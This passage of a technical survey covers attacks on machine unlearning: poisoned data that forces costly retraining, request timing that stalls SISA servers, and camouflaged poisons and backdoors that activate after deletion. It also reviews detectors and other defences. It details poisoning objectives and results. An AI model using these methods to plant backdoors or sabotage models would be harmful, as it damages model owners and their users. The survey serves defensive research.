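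To calculate these responses, the attacker must know how the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ react to a change in the poisoned features $X_{\text{psn}}$. Tracing the change through a whole training run would be slow. But at the optimum the gradient of the training objective $R$ is zero, and it must still be zero after the features change and the model adjusts. This gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial X_{\text{psn}}} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial\, \nabla_\theta R}{\partial X_{\text{psn}}}.$$

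In the one-parameter model with data 2, 3, 4 and 11, the Hessian is 4, and raising the 11 by one unit changes the gradient by $-1$. By the formula, the parameter rises by 1/4, which is how much the mean of four numbers rises when one of them grows by 1.

### Three estimates of the cost

The most direct way to trigger retraining is to maximise what the owner adds to $\beta$. If $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights that deletion would cause and $X$ is the matrix of remaining examples, the first cost function is

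$$C = \|X\|_2\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2\,\|X\Delta\theta\|_2.$$

This is the gradient-residual bound from Guo and colleagues' algorithm without its constant factor. Because $\Delta\theta$ appears twice, doubling the change in the weights quadruples the increase in $\beta$. The time to evaluate the function grows with the number of remaining examples.

The influence norm, $\|\Delta\theta\|_2$, takes less computation because it measures only how far the weights move. The gradient norm, $\|\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta; D_{\text{psn}})\|_2$, takes even less because it doesn't need the Hessian. Regularisation gives the objective a minimum curvature in every direction, so the gradient norm puts an upper bound on the influence norm. With $n$ training examples and regularisation strength $\lambda$, the weights cannot move further than the gradient norm divided by $\lambda(n-1)$.

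For logistic regression, an example has a large gradient when the model gives its label a low probability. Without regularisation, a 3 that the model labels correctly with probability 0.95 has a gradient of length at most 0.05. If the attacker alters the example so that this probability falls to 0.1, the length can reach 0.9. The influence norm also depends on the gradient's direction. Suppose the Hessian is 1,000 in one direction and 10 in another. A gradient of length 0.5 moves the weights by 0.0005 if it points in the first direction and by 0.05 if it points in the second. An attacker who maximises the influence norm can therefore exploit features that vary little in the honest data, which an attacker who maximises the gradient norm would miss.

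The attacker can also avoid retraining at every step by training a model on the honest data alone and treating its weights as fixed while altering the poisoned examples. This assumes that the poisoned examples don't affect the model. Marchant and colleagues call the assumption dubious, since the examples must have some effect, but they find that it weakens the attack only slightly when those examples are few.

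### The effect on retraining

Marchant and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression with four datasets. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing. Both have ten classes, and their images are 28 by 28 pixels. Binary-MNIST contains only the 3s and 8s from MNIST. The human activity dataset contains 561 features computed from sensor signals, with labels for six activities.

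The standard settings were $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.0001$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and noise $\sigma = 10$. The attacker replaced 20 to 50 training examples with poisoned versions, depending on the dataset, and then requested deletion of the poisoned examples one at a time. The main measure was the retrain interval, the number of requests the owner handles with fast updates before the first full retraining. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

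| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Retrain interval without attack | Retrain interval with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.7% | 86.7% | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Binary-MNIST | 95.4% | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.6% | 75.6% | 119 | 38.9 |
| Human activity | 83.8% | 83.6% | 42.2 | 8.95 |

On Binary-MNIST, 20 poisoned images cut the interval from 132 to 8.15. The threshold for $\beta$ at these settings is about 2.3, so an ordinary deletion added about 0.017 on average and a poisoned one about 0.25, or about 15 times as much. Since $\beta$ grows with the square of the change in the weights, deleting a poisoned example needs to change them only about four times as much as deleting an ordinary one.

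The attack was weakest on Fashion-MNIST, where it still cut the interval by two thirds. Marchant and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a model trained on more data is less sensitive to each example, and because a fixed amount of alteration may matter less in images whose pixels already vary widely.

### The cost per request

The retrain interval does not show directly how much more the owner pays. Marchant and colleagues take from Guo and colleagues the figure that retraining is about three orders of magnitude slower than a fast update. If a fast update costs 1 unit and retraining costs 1,000, a retrain interval of $k$ means that the owner handles $k + 1$ requests for $k + 1{,}000$ units. The average cost per request is

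$$\frac{k + 1{,}000}{k + 1}.$$

For Binary-MNIST, this gives about 8.5 units without the attack and about 110 with it, so the attack multiplies the owner's computation by about 13. Unlearning still takes about one-ninth as much computation as retraining after every request, which would take 1,000 units each time.

These conclusions do not depend much on the assumed ratio. Guo and colleagues' measured times for handwritten digits give a ratio of 390, which means the computing time rises 11-fold, from about 3.9 to 43.5 units. Unlearning still takes about one-ninth as much time as always retraining. The added time is small for a model that trains in seconds, but it would matter far more for one that takes days to train.

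### Longer attacks and other settings

The attacker can continue the attack after the first retraining by requesting the deletion of more poisoned examples. In a second set of tests, Marchant and colleagues planted 500 poisoned examples and counted how many of the 500 deletion requests triggered retraining. On Binary-MNIST, the attack raised the share from 0.656 per cent to 7.69 per cent, or from about 3 retrainings to 38. The owner's average computation would rise from about 7.6 to 78 units per request. Retrainings rose from about 6 to 22 on MNIST, from 4 to 11 on Fashion-MNIST, and from 12 to 47 on the human activity data.

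Retraining became moderately more frequent over the 500 requests. According to Marchant and colleagues, this was probably because the attacker took a shortcut and designed the poisoned examples against a model trained only on honest data. The owner's first model had also learned from the poisoned examples. As the owner deleted them, its model came to resemble the one the attacker had used, and each remaining poisoned example did more harm.

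Large numbers of poisoned examples are also easier to notice. Accuracy on Binary-MNIST fell from 95.5 to 94.7 per cent with 500 of them but didn't change with 20. A conference poster by Marchant and colleagues gives the 500 as 0.83 per cent of the training set, which implies 60,000 images. Binary-MNIST contains only two of the ten digits, so the true share was probably nearer 4 per cent.

The owner's choice of noise $\sigma$ and regularisation $\lambda$ matters too. The table below gives results for Binary-MNIST. The accuracy is for a model trained without poisoned data.

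| $\sigma$ | $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Interval without attack | Interval with attack | Requests causing retraining, without attack | Requests causing retraining, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.58 | 0.07 | 21.7% | 27.4% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 | 0 | 16.3% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.22 | 5.65% | 53.6% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 48.4 | 0.404% | 1.88% |
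| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 | 0.27 | 9.67% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 | 0.656% | 7.69% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 | 0% | 0.132% |

When the attacker planted a single example with $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, deleting it triggered retraining every time, so the interval fell to zero. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.00001$, the interval was zero even without an attack, so unlearning had no advantage that an attack could remove.

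The retrain interval can overstate the attack's effect over a long run. At $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the attack cut the interval from 5.80 to zero, a 100 per cent reduction, but retraining over 500 requests became only 2.3 times as frequent. At the standard settings, the interval fell by a smaller percentage, but retraining became about 12 times as frequent. Marchant and colleagues conclude that the attack has the most effect where unlearning would otherwise work best.

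### What the attacker needs

The attack works with fairly small alterations. By default, Marchant and colleagues let the attacker change an image's pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a total of 39.2. This is equivalent to turning about 39 of the 784 pixels from black to white. A tenth of that limit, or about four pixels, reduced the interval on Binary-MNIST from 131 to 72.3. Ten times the default reduced it to 3.42. Removing the limit gave 3.54, which is no better, and the images no longer looked like digits.

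Spreading the alteration evenly is less effective. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.05, the interval fell only to 82.2, compared with 8.15 under the default limit. Both limits allow the same maximum total change, but the default lets the attacker concentrate it on the pixels where it has the most effect. The interval was 48.9 with a limit of 0.1 per pixel and 5.63 with a limit of 0.5.

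It is uncertain whether a person would notice the alterations. The poster calls them imperceptible, but the paper reports no test with human viewers and acknowledges criticism that limits of this kind fail to match what people perceive. Thirty-nine altered pixels in such a small image could well be visible to someone who looked.

Crafting the 20 images for Binary-MNIST took less than a minute on one graphics processor, whichever cost function the attacker used.

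| Cost function | Poison's effect on the model | Retrain interval | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-residual bound | Included | 6.96 | 39.2 s |
| Gradient-residual bound | Ignored | 7.08 | 24.4 s |
| Influence norm | Included | 7.98 | 29.0 s |
| Influence norm | Ignored | 8.15 | 8.72 s |
| Gradient norm | Included | 16.34 | 23.1 s |
| Gradient norm | Ignored | 19.21 | 3.54 s |

The influence norm with the shortcut is nearly as effective as the full calculation and takes less than a quarter of the time, so Marchant and colleagues used it as the default. In the runs with 500 poisoned examples, it was more effective with the shortcut, triggering retraining on 7.69 per cent of requests, compared with 5.07 per cent without it.

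Grey-box attackers, who crafted the examples on substitute data, did about as well as white-box attackers. Their retrain interval was 19.0 on MNIST and 7.88 on Binary-MNIST, compared with 18.5 and 8.15 for white-box attackers. But the substitute data were the datasets' own test images, which closely resemble the training images. A real attacker might only have data that are less similar.

### Methods the attack cannot slow down

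The attack works only if the unlearning method's running time depends on the data. Marchant and colleagues list linear regression, naive Bayes (a simple classifier based on counting) and nearest-neighbour classifiers as immune, because a formula can update them exactly, in the same time for any example. With a squared-error loss, the constant $\gamma$ in the update of $\beta$ is zero, so no data can raise $\beta$ above zero.

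Methods that run for a fixed number of steps are also immune, because a poisoned example cannot make them run longer. Marchant and colleagues cite two 2020 methods for deep networks by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto as examples. Koloskova and colleagues' noisy training also allows a fixed number of steps. Poisoned examples may still cause other damage. Golatkar and colleagues' methods do not guarantee that the data have been erased, so Marchant and colleagues warn that poisoned examples might prevent proper erasure or leave the model in an unpredictable state.

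Other methods may be vulnerable, though Marchant and colleagues did not test them. They expect the attack to carry over most easily to certified methods that, like Guo and colleagues', perturb a model and then approximate the new optimum of a strongly convex loss. They also consider an efficient deletion algorithm for k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups, to be vulnerable. But the computation needed for a deletion there changes in abrupt jumps, so an attacker could not use gradients to craft the poisoned examples.

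### Countermeasures and their costs

A model owner could try to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. Standard anomaly detection may miss them because they differ only slightly from genuine examples. The owner could also reject examples with a large influence on the model, since the attack increases the influence of poisoned examples, but this would also remove some genuine examples.

Stronger regularisation makes the model less sensitive to every example. With $\sigma = 10$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 lengthened the interval under attack from 8.15 to 512, where a request takes about 3 units on average. Accuracy fell from 95.4 to 92.6 per cent, and to 92.0 per cent with the poisoned data. Errors therefore rose by more than half on this two-class problem, an increase that an owner with a harder problem might not accept.

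More noise raises the threshold for $\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, increasing $\sigma$ from 1 to 10 lengthened the interval under attack from 0.22 to 8.15 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But with $\lambda = 0.00001$, the same increase reduced the interval without an attack from 3.58 to zero. This is probably because strong noise combined with weak regularisation drives the weights to large values, where the loss is almost flat. $H^{-1}$ is therefore large, and each deletion moves the weights a long way.

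Marchant and colleagues also suggest collecting more data and adversarial training, in which the owner deliberately trains on altered examples, but they did not test either against the attack. They expect that making a model more robust will reduce its accuracy, as similar defences do elsewhere in machine learning.

An owner might instead adopt an unlearning method that never retrains. Poisoned examples could still take more work to remove than ordinary ones, so the attack might remain partly effective. Marchant and colleagues also doubt that such a method could stay close to the model retraining would produce indefinitely, since errors would build up over successive updates without retraining to reset them.

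Batching caps the computation per request. In a baseline used by Bourtoule and colleagues, the owner collects $K$ requests and then retrains the whole model once. With $K = 20$ and the figures above, this takes 50 units per request whatever the data contain, less than half the 110 units that certified removal takes under attack. However, the old model still carries the influence of the data until the batch is full, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires erasure "without undue delay".

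Marchant and colleagues call for a theory of the trade-off between indistinguishability from retraining, the amount of computation and accuracy. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) analyse a similar trade-off in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*. Their weaker guarantee protects only against someone who sees what the system has stored, not someone who knows all the remaining data. Under this guarantee, a system that stores and uses fewer examples can update faster. Their algorithm for linear classification selects which examples to learn from, so an attacker would presumably have to craft examples that it selects.

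### Later attacks on the cost of unlearning

Later work has moved from poisoned data to the timing and placement of requests. *ERASER* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that answers queries with a SISA model and pauses to retrain whenever a deletion request arrives. An attacker who submits each new request just as the previous retraining ends can block all queries. Less frequent requests still delay queries. If retraining takes time $r$ and requests arrive at regular intervals $s \ge r$, a query waits $r^2/(2s)$ on average. If retraining takes 10 minutes, the average wait is 50 seconds for hourly requests and 2.5 minutes for requests every 20 minutes.

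ERASER reduces the delay by postponing deletions that cannot affect an answer. Suppose ten shards vote 7 to 3 for class A, and one of the seven has a deletion pending. Even if retraining changed that shard's vote to B, A would still win by 6 to 4, so the server can reply at once. If three of the seven had deletions pending, B could win by 6 to 4, and the server would have to retrain first. Postponing also lets the server handle several requests for the same shard with one retraining.

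An attacker can undermine this saving without poisoning any data, by spreading deletion requests evenly across shards. Several colluding data owners take turns submitting requests to different shards, so that requests for the same shard are as far apart as possible. In Hu and colleagues' test, this increased waiting times and brought computation close to its theoretical upper limit.

Hu and colleagues recommend assigning examples to shards at random, so that attackers cannot deliberately spread their requests across shards. This reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. With ten shards, ten requests aimed at different shards affect all ten, while ten random requests affect 6.5 on average. Attackers may also be able to work out the assignment. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, the attacker guessed an example's shard from the confidence of the individual models, so the owner would have to hide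 those models as well.

A person with no data in the training set can also slow ERASER down by querying it with images of random noise. These images tend to divide the shards' votes, which makes it more likely that a pending deletion could change the result and that the server will have to retrain. Hu and colleagues replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of some queries with noisy images and found longer waits and more retraining. They suggest that the server detect such images or refuse to answer when the model's confidence is very low.

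*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much computation a deep network needs to handle a hostile sequence of deletions. Its variant of SISA places examples that people are likely to delete together in the same shards. When a shard retrains, it also learns to imitate the predictions of unaffected shards. This improves accuracy but makes the shards depend on each other. If someone later deletes data from one shard, the owner must also retrain every shard that learned from it, directly or through other shards.

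S K and colleagues ran eight deletion requests designed to let these dependencies build up, on a network of 11.2 million parameters trained on small colour photographs. Five of the eight requests forced the owner to retrain shards that held none of the deleted data, and two forced the owner to retrain all ten shards. In total, the owner retrained shards 61 times, 27 per cent more than the 48 times needed if only shards holding deleted data had been retrained. This increase was much smaller than the one poisoned data caused in the tests on logistic regression. But S K and colleagues wrote the sequence by hand as a stress test and did not search for the one that would force the most retraining. In another sequence of ten requests, which alternated between deletions from particular classes and deletions spread over all of them, the owner did not have to retrain any extra shards.

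Research on large language models has concentrated on harms other than added computation. *FIT to Forget* (2026) compares an attacker's rapid stream of deletion requests to a denial-of-service attack, but the harm it describes is that repeated updates degrade the model's abilities. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) sorts attacks on unlearning into those that activate backdoors, those that manipulate the model's behaviour and those that leak private data, with no category for attacks that increase the computation needed for deletion.

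A search of preprints up to late 2026 found no tests of poisoning attacks that increase the computation needed for unlearning in deep networks or large language models. Marchant and colleagues had called deep models an important case to study once certified unlearning methods existed for them. The nearest precedent they cite is a 2021 attack by Hong and colleagues on the ordinary use of a model, not on unlearning. It altered inputs to networks that normally stop early on easy cases, making them run 1.5 to 5 times slower.

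## Poisoned data that takes effect only after a deletion

Poisoned data can also cause wrong predictions that appear only after a deletion. The attacker contributes one group of examples that would cause an error and another that cancels it, then later asks the owner to delete the cancelling group, which plays the same role as the −5 in the one-parameter model.

Di, Douglas and colleagues carried out this attack on image classifiers in *Hidden Poison* (2022). They call the harmful examples poisons and the cancelling ones camouflages. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one specific image. For example, a social media platform might use a classifier to block indecent pictures. An attacker could make it allow one such picture of a politician by sending the deletion request shortly before an election. Ordinary poisoning gives the attacker little control over the timing.

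### How the attacker builds the two groups

The simplest camouflage is a copy of the poison with the opposite label. Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the loss on an example is $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score. A poison $(x, y)$ and its copy $(x, -y)$ together contribute

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0,$$

so the pair has no effect on training. Deleting the copy leaves the poison with its full effect. The cancellation is exact only for this loss and for two classes. An owner could also defeat it by discarding every image that appears with both labels.

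Di and colleagues' main method keeps all labels correct. The attacker starts from ordinary images and changes each pixel by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. To make a model mistake one photograph of a deer for a bird, the attacker alters bird photographs to serve as poisons and other deer photographs to serve as camouflages. The alterations to the poisons aim to make training on them push the parameters in the same direction as training on the target image with the label "bird" would. The camouflages push towards the label "deer". The attacker measures the agreement between two directions by the cosine of the angle between their gradients,

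$$\frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_1\|_2\,\|g_2\|_2},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way. This requires a trained model on which the attacker can compute gradients, and the main tests assume that the attacker knows the architecture of the owner's model.

### Success under full retraining

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. Poisons and camouflages each made up 0.6 per cent of the data, or 300 images. The owner deleted data by retraining the model from scratch. Di and colleagues calculate the camouflage success rate only from trials in which the poison worked, so the last column of the table multiplies it by the poison success rate to give the success rate of the whole attack.

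| Network | Poison works after deletion | Camouflage hides it before deletion | Whole attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 20% |

The whole attack worked in 14 of 30 trials, with five trials per network. In ten others, the poison worked but the camouflage failed, so the error was already present before the deletion. On VGG-16, overall accuracy was 87.5 per cent before the deletion and 87.4 per cent after it.

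A linear classifier that separated animals from machines was easier to attack. With 0.2 per cent poisons and 0.4 per cent camouflages, the attack worked in 7 of 10 trials. Models trained on larger photographs were harder to attack. On two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the whole attack worked in only 20 to 38 per cent of trials, even though the attacker altered about 13 per cent of the training data. Accuracy also varied by up to 7 percentage points, which an owner might notice.

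The amounts of poison and camouflage data must be balanced. On ResNet-18, with 1 per cent of each, the camouflage hid the poison in 80 per cent of trials, but this fell to 20 per cent when the attacker doubled the amount of poison.

Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a threat, because an attacker can rehearse the attack privately and submit only a version that works. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. But each of their trials used a different target image, and some images may be hard to attack, so the results do not show that repeated attempts on the same image would be independent.

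### Backdoors that a deletion activates

The same idea can hide a backdoor, which affects every input that carries the trigger. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the poisons are images with the trigger and the label of the attacker's chosen class. The camouflages carry the same trigger but have correct labels. While both groups are in the training data, the model learns that the trigger is a poor predictor of the class. After the camouflages are deleted, every remaining image with the trigger has the attacker's label.

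Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the model or the other training data. For a trigger such as a small sticker, poisons made up at most 1 per cent of the original training set and camouflages at most 2 per cent. SISA made the attack harder because the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of shards, but slicing made little difference.

In *UBA-Inf*, Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) reduced the number of camouflages. Their attacker trains a substitute model and uses the influence function to adjust each camouflage so that it weakens the trigger as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, 200 camouflages could hide 600 poisons. The attacker does not see the owner's model but needs similar data, which in the tests was a tenth of the training set.

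The next table gives the attack success rate with a sticker-like trigger. PUMA is an approximate method based on influence functions, and the first-order update comes from Warnecke and colleagues.

| Dataset | Before deletion | After full retraining | After PUMA | After first-order update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.9% | 100% | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| MNIST | 29.4% | 100% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs | 22.2% | 99.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
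| Tiny ImageNet | 16.6% | 92.3% | 71.7% | 64.3% |

Full retraining changed accuracy on clean images by at most about half a percentage point, while the approximate methods lowered it by up to 5.6 points. SISA did not stop the attack either. With five shards on CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 17.0 to 99.9 per cent, although the attacker had to raise the poisons from 1.2 to 2 per cent of the data and the camouflages from 0.4 to 1 per cent.

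One trigger that left all labels correct had a success rate of only 5.2 per cent on traffic signs after full retraining. The success rates before deletion are also well above zero, so an owner who happened to test the right trigger would find the backdoor before the deletion.

### Deletions that create or strengthen a trigger

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, use deletion differently. Their attacker deletes ordinary examples instead of camouflages, and in one version poisons nothing at all. The attacker contributes genuine data and then searches for a subset $D_u$ to delete, together with a faint pattern $\tau$ to use as the trigger:

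$$\min_{D_u,\,\tau}\; \alpha L_{\text{clean}} + \beta L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma |D_u|.$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the updated model's loss on normal images, and $L_{\text{trigger}}$ is its loss on images with the trigger, measured against the label the attacker wants. The last term keeps the number of deletions small.

In the other version, the attacker picks the trigger first and adds it to a few training images already in the chosen class. This creates a weak link between trigger and class, which the attacker strengthens by deleting other images they contributed. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 37.4 per cent of the time before any deletion. The table shows the results after a first-order update of a ResNet-18 model, whose accuracy was about 91 per cent before the deletion.

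| Attacker's share of training data | Poisoned data | Data deleted | Accuracy after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 2.1% | 87.1% | 72.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| 50% | None | 4.1% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 3.9% | 79.4% | 86.3% |

Poisoning did not raise the success rate here, but it lets the attacker use any trigger. Without poisoning, the attacker must use whatever pattern the search produces.

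Random deletion with a random trigger succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. Because this comparison changes both the deletions and the trigger, it cannot show how much the deletions contribute. A pattern optimised against a neural network can cause errors without any deletions, as in evasion attacks, and Liu, Wang and colleagues do not report how well their optimised trigger works on the original model.

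The update itself may also cause some of the damage. In the version without poisoning, a higher unlearning rate made the attack more successful and the model less accurate, although retraining without the same images would give the same result whatever the rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this version only with approximate methods. They tested the poisoning version with SISA, and it did better than random deletion, but their attacker could poison 3 per cent of the data and knew which shards held the poisoned data. The evidence that a backdoor survives exact unlearning is therefore much stronger for camouflaged poisoning than for deletion of genuine data alone.

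Attackers without access to the model did worse. They trained a substitute to imitate its predictions, and their success rate ranged from 22.3 to 64.8 per cent without poisoning and from 49.1 to 77.3 per cent with it.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later attacks mainly try to require less of the attacker or leave less evidence. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares poisons and camouflages without access to the owner's model. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) spreads a weak signal over several classes during training and amplifies it by deleting unpoisoned examples, so the deletion request contains nothing suspicious. *BadFU* (2025) applies camouflaged backdoors to federated learning.

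Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, object that earlier attacks leave lasting traces that someone analysing the model might find. They propose a backdoor that the attacker can use and then remove through unlearning. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that an attack's success is hard to keep low before the deletion and high after it when all labels must be correct. Its method trains two generators, one for triggers tailored to each image and one for camouflages, while simulating the owner's unlearning. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack succeeded less often before deletion and more often afterwards than the backdoors it was compared with.

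### Why inspection and exact unlearning do not stop the attack

An owner who inspects the model before the deletion finds little because the camouflages prevent the error, which would appear only in a model trained without them. To find it in advance, the owner would have to guess which examples people will ask to delete and test a model trained without those examples.

Huang and colleagues tested whether Neural Cleanse could detect the camouflaged backdoor. This scanner looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign every image to a given class. A class with an unusually small pattern gets a low anomaly index, and an index below −2 counts as a detection. On CIFAR-10, the index was −0.75 with 600 poisons and 200 camouflages, so the scanner missed the backdoor. With 1,000 poisons and the same number of camouflages, the index was −3.68, so an attacker who adds too many poisons can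 still be caught.

Inspecting the training data did not stop the attack either. Two filters for suspicious examples detected only about 10 per cent of the camouflaged poisons. A third detected about 30 per cent at best, and the remaining poisons still gave the attack a success rate of more than 85 per cent after deletion. Di and colleagues likewise found that their altered images had much the same feature distribution as clean ones, so filters based on those features would not separate them.

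Exact unlearning cannot prevent this attack, because the attacker wants the model that retraining produces. The poisons stay in the training data, since nobody has asked to delete them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the attack worked better with full retraining than with either approximate method. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that any poisons left in the data bring the trigger back even after full retraining, so an owner who discovers the attack must find all of them.

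Scanning again after the deletion is more promising. Neural Cleanse then easily detected the sticker-like trigger, with an index of −4.82. But the attacker can switch to a trigger optimised to resemble the chosen class, and none of three scanners detected that kind after deletion. Huang and colleagues also consider a full scan after every request too slow to be practical. An attack on a single image has no trigger to find, and one more error hardly changes the accuracy on 10,000 test images.

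### What the attack depends on

The attacker must have contributed both the poisons and the camouflages. Together these come to 600 images in Di and colleagues' main test and 800 in Huang and colleagues', which a few accounts could supply to a service that collects data from the public. Liu, Wang and colleagues' attacker needs far more, since 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images and 50 per cent is 25,000. An owner could make camouflaged attacks harder by deleting everything a requester has contributed, which would remove the poisons along with the camouflages. The attacker would then need separate accounts for the two groups.

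An owner who collects data from the web may also miss some of the attacker's images. Di and colleagues removed equal shares of both groups at random before training. The whole attack worked in about 80 per cent of trials when 30 per cent of the images were missing, but in only 20 per cent when 10 or 40 per cent were missing. With five trials per setting, these results are too erratic to show how many images can be missing before the attack fails.

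The attack also requires the owner to carry out nearly all of the deletion. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that fully retraining the model without half of the camouflages raised the attack's success rate only from 21.9 to 32.8 per cent. Removing 80 per cent of them raised it to 70.6 per cent, and removing 90 per cent raised it to 86.9 per cent. An owner who refused one request in five would therefore reduce the damage but not prevent it.

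Other people's deletions can interfere with the attack if the owner uses an approximate method. When the owner removed the 200 camouflages alone with the first-order update, the attack's success rate was 83.6 per cent. It was 53.5 per cent in a batch with 1,800 clean images and 19.7 per cent in a batch with 4,800, which is below the rate before deletion. The largest batch also lowered the model's accuracy to 84.5 per cent. Batching gave less protection with PUMA, where the success rate was still 67.1 per cent in the largest batch. It gives none with full retraining, which removes the camouflages completely whatever else is in the batch.

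Later training on new data can erase the backdoor, although the deletion delays this. Huang and colleagues simulated an owner who keeps updating a model with clean data. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 per cent about 20 epochs (passes through the current data) after the last poisoned examples arrived. The camouflaged backdoor faded at a similar rate until the attacker requested the deletion. Its success rate then jumped, stayed around 70 to 80 per cent, and fell below 50 per cent after about 80 epochs. These results apply to an owner who trains only on the new data; retraining from scratch on the whole stored dataset would include the poisons again.

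Deliberately repairing the model after the deletion can work faster. When the owner had deleted the data by full retraining, fine-tuning (a short further round of training) cut the success rate of the sticker-like trigger from 100 to 10.1 per cent, but that of the optimised trigger only from 96.3 to 90.5 per cent. When the owner had used an approximate method, the optimised trigger still succeeded about 53 per cent of the time after fine-tuning.

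### Detecting the deletion requests

An owner can also try to recognise malicious requests before carrying them out. Comparing each request with stored fingerprints of the training data does not expose camouflages, because they are in the training set. Huang and colleagues also argue that Qian and colleagues' defence, which compares an example's gradient with those of typical examples in its class, would fail. Their evidence is a plot in which the gradients of camouflages and clean images are thoroughly mixed, rather than a test of the defence.

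Zhang and colleagues propose two detectors designed for these attacks. One measures how uncertain the model is about an image that somebody wants deleted, using the Gini impurity of its predicted probabilities $p_c$:

$$G = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2.$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of about 0.02, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.48. A camouflage should score higher than a clean image because the poisons teach the model to associate the camouflage's trigger with another class. The other detector, for SISA, compares the predictions of the shards' models, which should disagree more about camouflages.

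Zhang and colleagues report that both detectors work against their attack, but less well with more shards. Huang and colleagues retested the detectors on CIFAR-10 with full retraining. When the uncertainty-based detector's threshold was set to reject 10 per cent of clean images, Zhang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 42.3 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent for Huang and colleagues' attack. On the other three datasets, the success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack still exceeded 80 per cent.

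Comparing shards worked much better on some data. With three shards, it cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 1.7 per cent on traffic signs and to 23.0 per cent on MNIST, but only from 99.98 to 92.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. With five shards, the rate rose back to 55.4 per cent on traffic signs and 59.9 per cent on MNIST.

At the threshold used in the uncertainty test, an owner who rejects flagged requests would also refuse one in ten legitimate deletions, which may breach the right to erasure. The owner could instead use the detector to select requests for a closer check, such as a scan of the updated model before release.

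## Requests that alter the data or name data never used in training

An attacker who planted nothing before training can put the harmful content in the request itself. The attacker may ask the model owner to modify training data, or to delete data that was never used in training, such as slightly altered copies of real training images.

### How the attacker designs a modification request

Qian and colleagues treat the attack as a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker has $S$ target images $x_s$ and wants the updated model to give each one a chosen label $y_s$, for instance to classify a bird as a dog. The attacker also controls $P$ training examples and asks the owner to replace each image $x_p$ with $x_p - \delta_p$, leaving its label unchanged. The best alterations are those that win the most targets:

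$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_P} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}[F(x_s;\theta_u) = y_s] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_u = U(\theta^*, D, \{\delta_p\}), \quad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\theta_u$ are the parameters before and after the owner applies the unlearning method $U$. Most of the tests use $\epsilon = 8/255$, so a colour value of 100 on the usual 0 to 255 scale can become anything from 92 to 108.

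The attacker cannot improve the alterations gradually with this objective. A tiny change to $\delta_p$ usually leaves every prediction as it was, so the number of successes stays the same and its gradient is zero. Qian and colleagues therefore replace the count with a loss based on the class scores $F^c$ that the network computes before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\Psi = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \max\Big(\max_{c \ne y_s} F^c(x_s;\theta_u) - F^{y_s}(x_s;\theta_u),\; -\beta\Big).$$

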